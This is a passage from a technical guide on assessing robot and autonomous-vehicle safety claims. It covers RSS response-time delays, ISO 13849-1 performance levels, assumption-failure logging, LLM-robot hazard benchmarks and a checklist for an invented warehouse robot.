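The required distance also grows with every delay between sensing and braking. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, studied a car that can send its route planning to a nearby server by radio. This saves computing power in the car but slows its response. In 500 simulated runs, they made an obstacle appear in front of the car and timed its reaction. They then chose the time within which 99 percent of the responses occurred.

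The table applies their times to the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s.

| Where the planning runs | Response time | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| In the car | 0.319 s | 34.7 m |
| In the car, after switching back from the server | 0.373 s | 36.4 m |
| On the server | 0.450 s | 38.8 m |

Using the server adds 0.131 seconds and about 4.1 metres. Dehler and colleagues therefore add a "guarded" state to RSS. When the gap falls below 38.8 metres, the car keeps using the server but starts its own planner at a low rate. Below 36.4 metres, the car switches to its own planner and brakes. Starting the planner early cut the average switching time from 96 to 54 milliseconds.

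In eight drives on real streets, the guarded state avoided an unnecessary switch seven times and gave the car time to prepare for a necessary one six times. Four times, the situation went straight from safe to dangerous, so the car had no time to prepare.

An assessor would find weak points in the timing. The published procedure lets a car start using the server for planning as soon as the gap is safe for the car's own, faster planner. In the example, a car 35.5 metres behind another could switch to the server, although the server's slower response requires 38.8 metres. The car would then be too close for its actual response time until the next check reversed the decision.

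The response times are also not the strict upper limits that the RSS proof requires. Dehler and colleagues point out that a car planning ten times a second would exceed a 99 percent limit once every ten seconds on average. They consider this acceptable because the next response, a tenth of a second later, will very probably be on time. That is reasonable if delays are isolated, but a congested radio network can delay many responses in a row.

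The simulation left out the time that real sensors and object detection need. On the real car, the researchers used 0.789 seconds for local planning, including 0.3 seconds they added to make critical situations easier to create. The remaining 0.489 seconds is about 1.5 times the simulated time.

Delay increases the warehouse robot's required gap by an even larger percentage. If its response time rises from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, the gap grows from 3.19 to 3.62 metres. An assessor should ask for the longest response time measured on the finished robot, with every stage listed.

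The Siemens paper *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* is a useful model because an outsider can check its total stopping time. It lists each stage of the humanoid's stop and marks its time as specified by a supplier, configured by an engineer or measured in a test. It gives the worst case as about 1.1 seconds, but the stages add up to that only if the wireless message arrives within 39 milliseconds, the longest delay in its usual range. The system allows up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost. That delay raises the total to 1.27 seconds, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover another 24 centimetres in the added time. In 12 tests of a lost connection, the robot took between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds to stand still.

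### Performance levels for the hardware

A correct rule doesn't protect anyone if the computer running it has frozen. ISO 13849-1 uses five performance levels, from a to e, to grade the parts of a machine's control system that perform a safety function, such as stopping when someone comes too close. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, gives the permitted rate of dangerous failures for each level. The last column applies these rates to the earlier fleet of 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day.

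| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 73 to 730 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 22 to 73 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 7 to 22 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 0.7 to 7 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.07 to 0.7 |

BSI (2023) defines a dangerous failure as one that prevents a safety function from operating when required, or makes it less likely to operate. Such a failure leads to an accident only if someone needs the protection before the fault is found.

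The required level depends on how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. The guide's example is a paper-cutting guillotine, which needs level e because it can sever a hand, the operator reaches under the blade many times an hour, and the blade drops too fast to avoid.

To reach a level, a design must have a low failure rate and also limit the effect of faults. A single channel of ordinary components can reach level b at most, because one fault may disable it. A single channel that tests itself regularly can reach level d. More demanding designs use two channels, so either can still stop the machine if the other fails.

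The level applies to the whole chain, from the sensor through the controller to the brakes or power switches. In a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop, the three stages have failure rates of 0.9, 5.0 and 1.45 per billion hours, about 7.4 in total. If one stage has no established failure rate, nobody can calculate the total.

This is why an assessor gives no credit for a correct rule that runs on unrated hardware. Suppose the warehouse robot's shield runs on the same ordinary computer as its policy, and that computer freezes once every 1,000 hours. The protective stop then fails 1,000 times as often as level d allows, even though the proof is correct. If nobody knows how often the computer freezes, the assessor can't assume a better figure.

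The Siemens researchers apply this reasoning to their own robot. Its onboard computer has no safety rating, so they claim no safety level for the software on it that receives the stop command. The robot also has a laser-based system that stops it in front of obstacles. This system may prevent collisions, but the researchers leave it out of the safety case because they have not established its failure rate or its independence from other parts.

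Good hardware can't correct a bad rule either. Hauke and colleagues warn that even the best failure rates don't help if the designers overlooked something fundamental. If an engineer enters 1.2 m/s as the highest walking speed, even a highly reliable level e controller will apply a distance that is too short. Two channels can also fail together, such as when a voltage surge damages both controllers.

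A learned person detector is particularly hard to place in this scheme. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the software section of the current standard contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence, so a manufacturer can't show that a detector in the safety chain is dependable just by following that section. It is simpler to leave the detector outside the chain and rely on a rated scanner for the final decision to stop.

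### What one certificate covers

Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (February 2026) announced a certificate for an arm that works at up to 10 m/s without a fence. The arm detects nearby objects and adjusts its speed. According to the company, the testing firm SGS Fimko certified it to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, and all 47 of its safety functions reach performance level d.

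This is much more specific than "provably safe", but it is the vendor's account. An assessor should read the certificate itself, including any conditions on speed, load and surroundings.

ISO 10218-1 covers the robot as a product. The announcement does not mention ISO 10218-2, which covers the finished installation and contains the rules for speed and separation monitoring. A customer who fits a knife to the arm or places it beside a busy aisle has to assess that installation separately.

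Level d also describes how often the safety functions may fail, not whether their distances are long enough. The announcement gives no stopping time or assumed human speed, so a reader can't calculate the separation distance. It also doesn't mention a learned policy, although it attributes the arm's abilities to "Physical AI".

### When people exceed the assumed limits

Even a carefully chosen assumption about the limits of human movement will sometimes be too low. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, a person moves faster than the warehouse robot's rule assumes. If the robot has 500 encounters a day, this happens once every 20 days on average. In a fleet of 100 such robots, it would happen five times a day.

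Exceeding one assumed limit does not necessarily cause a collision, because the rule also assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose someone hurries straight toward the robot at 2.0 m/s instead of the assumed 1.6, starting at the minimum distance of 3.19 metres. The rule would require 3.70 metres at that speed. But if the robot is driving steadily and its brakes achieve 2.5 m/s² on a dry floor, it travels 0.75 metres and stops in 0.8 seconds. The person covers 1.6 metres in that time, leaving a gap of 0.84 metres. A collision would require a fast person on a direct path at close range while the robot was also near its own limits.

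If one exceeded limit in 100 led to contact with a moving robot, a single robot would hit someone about every five and a half years, and the fleet of 100 would do so every 20 days. One in 100 is only an illustration, and a manufacturer has to establish the real proportion from records.

Other assumptions fail too, and the assessor can add up their rates. If people move too fast in 1 encounter out of 10,000, the sensors miss someone in 1 out of 20,000, and the robot responds late in 1 out of 100,000, then at most 1.6 encounters out of 10,000 involve any of these failures. This limit holds even if the failures tend to occur together. Improving the response time would barely change the total here.

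To measure these rates, the robot has to log every encounter, because a count of exceeded limits means little without the number of encounters. Each record should contain:

- The time, the place and the smallest gap.
- The person's highest speed, alongside the assumed limit.
- The robot's speed, load, response time and actual braking rate.
- The command from the policy and what the shield did with it.
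- The distance left over when the robot stopped.

When a limit is exceeded, the robot should also save the sensor data from several seconds before and after. An engineer can then tell whether a worker ran or the scanner misjudged a moving carton. The remaining distance shows how close the event came to a collision.

The robot's own log omits anyone its sensors missed. A separate camera can find these people at least part of the time. A camera system like the one in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* could also check the robot's count of encounters.

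A log with no cases of people exceeding the assumed speed supports a claimed rate only if it covers enough encounters. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000 encounters, the manufacturer needs about 30,000 independent encounters with no cases. At 500 a day, that takes 60 days. If the log shows 12 cases in that time, the true rate is probably about four times the assumed rate. The operator should then slow the robot or raise the assumed speed, much as IEEE 3321 advises developers to validate their values against performance targets.

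### Hazards that no distance rule covers

A robot can keep the right distance from everyone and still spill acid or park in front of an emergency exit. The safety rule may even cause the second problem, because a robot that stops for a person near the exit may stay there during a fire.

Designers can write separate rules for such hazards, but only for the ones someone has thought of. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) use a language model to turn general rules into precise ones for the robot's surroundings, then prove that the robot's plans obey the precise rules. They acknowledge that the robot is safe only if those rules match what the designer meant.

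Several recent benchmarks test whether robots notice hazards of this kind. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested five AI models on 23 simulated tasks, some with electrical, fire, chemical or knife hazards. In one task, the robot had to water a plant beside a power strip, which it needed to move first. All five models completed the easiest version every time when there was no power strip, but when there was one, they completed the task safely in 0 to 73 percent of runs.

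Across all the hazardous tasks that a robot could do safely, GPT-4o scored best, at 64 percent, and the weakest model scored 12 percent. These are older models, and newer ones may do better. The kinds of mistake are more informative than the scores:

- When a person's hand was near the fruit it had to cut, GPT-4o mini identified the hazard in all 100 runs but never asked for help. Every run ended unsafely. GPT-4o asked for help in 88 runs and finished safely in 80.
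- In one version of the watering task, GPT-4o mini recognized the electrical hazard every time. In 52 of 100 runs, its first plan put the power strip somewhere else without picking it up first, and all 52 ended unsafely.
- Across four tasks, an explicit warning about the hazard made GPT-4o leave the scene safe more often. But the share of runs that it completed safely fell by 38 percentage points, because it often failed to finish the task.

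An assessor should not accept evidence that a robot recognizes a hazard as evidence that it will deal with the hazard. Zhang and colleagues score safety by the final state, so a robot that swung a knife past someone's hand and then put it down properly could pass.

Benchmarks from 2026 cover a wider range. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) has 75 tasks, including some beside a simulated person. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts 66 scenarios into 13 categories, such as excessive force, heat, contradictory instructions and blocked views. According to *SafeStage* (2026), the SafeManip benchmark checks the whole motion for problems such as contamination or unsafe release, and OopsieVerse measures damage from impacts, heat and liquids.

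The benchmark's list of hazards also needs checking. *HazardArena* (2026) lists pouring acid into water as a chemical hazard, but chemists normally dilute acid this way because adding water to acid can make it boil and spatter. A robot trained to avoid pouring acid into water might learn to add water to acid instead, which is more dangerous. For a particular workplace, a list of hazards from the people who work there is likely to be more useful than a general score.

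### A checklist with a warehouse example

DGUV reports that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to specify what triggers each safety function, what the machine must then do, how quickly, and when it may restart. The checklist below extends these requirements to the whole claim. Its answers describe the invented warehouse robot, not a real product.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Answer for the warehouse robot |
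|---|---|---|
| Which harm does the proof exclude? | The exact theorem | Touching a person while moving. People may still walk into it once it has stopped. |
| Does the robot follow the proved rule? | Software version and tests at set distances | Yes. The shield checks every command, and the robot passed tests at five distances. |
| What must people do? | Assumed limits and recordings from the site | Walk at 1.6 m/s or less. People often run at the loading dock, so the robot does not go there. |
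| What must the robot do? | Brake tests with the heaviest load and worst floor | Brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder. **Open:** the maker tested it only without a load. |
| What can the sensors get wrong? | Error limits and missed people per encounter | Up to 0.1 m of error. The scanner misses arms above its beam, so loads may not overhang the base. |
| How long is the response time? | The longest time for each stage, measured on the robot | 0.2 s from detection to braking. |
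| What distance follows? | The full calculation | 3.19 + 0.10 = 3.29 m at full speed. |
| How reliable is the hardware? | A performance level for the whole chain | Level d for the scanner, controller and brakes together. The policy runs on a separate computer. |
| How often do the assumptions fail? | A log of all encounters | Two people exceeded 1.6 m/s in 30,000 encounters. At least 0.8 m remained each time. |
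| When may it restart? | The restart rule and a test | When the required gap is clear again. |
| Which hazards fall outside the rule? | A separate risk assessment by people who know the site | Spills and blocked exits. It carries no acids, and its routes avoid fire doors. |
| Which changes require a new check? | A written list | New brakes, tyres, loads, sensors or routes. A new policy does not affect the distance rule. |

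The assessor should not accept the claim until the manufacturer has repeated the brake test with a full load. If the robot passes, the assessor could replace "this robot is provably safe" with a narrower statement: "On the approved routes and with approved loads, this robot will have stopped before it touches any person its scanner detects walking at up to 1.6 m/s, provided the protective system is working. That system has at most one dangerous failure per million hours."
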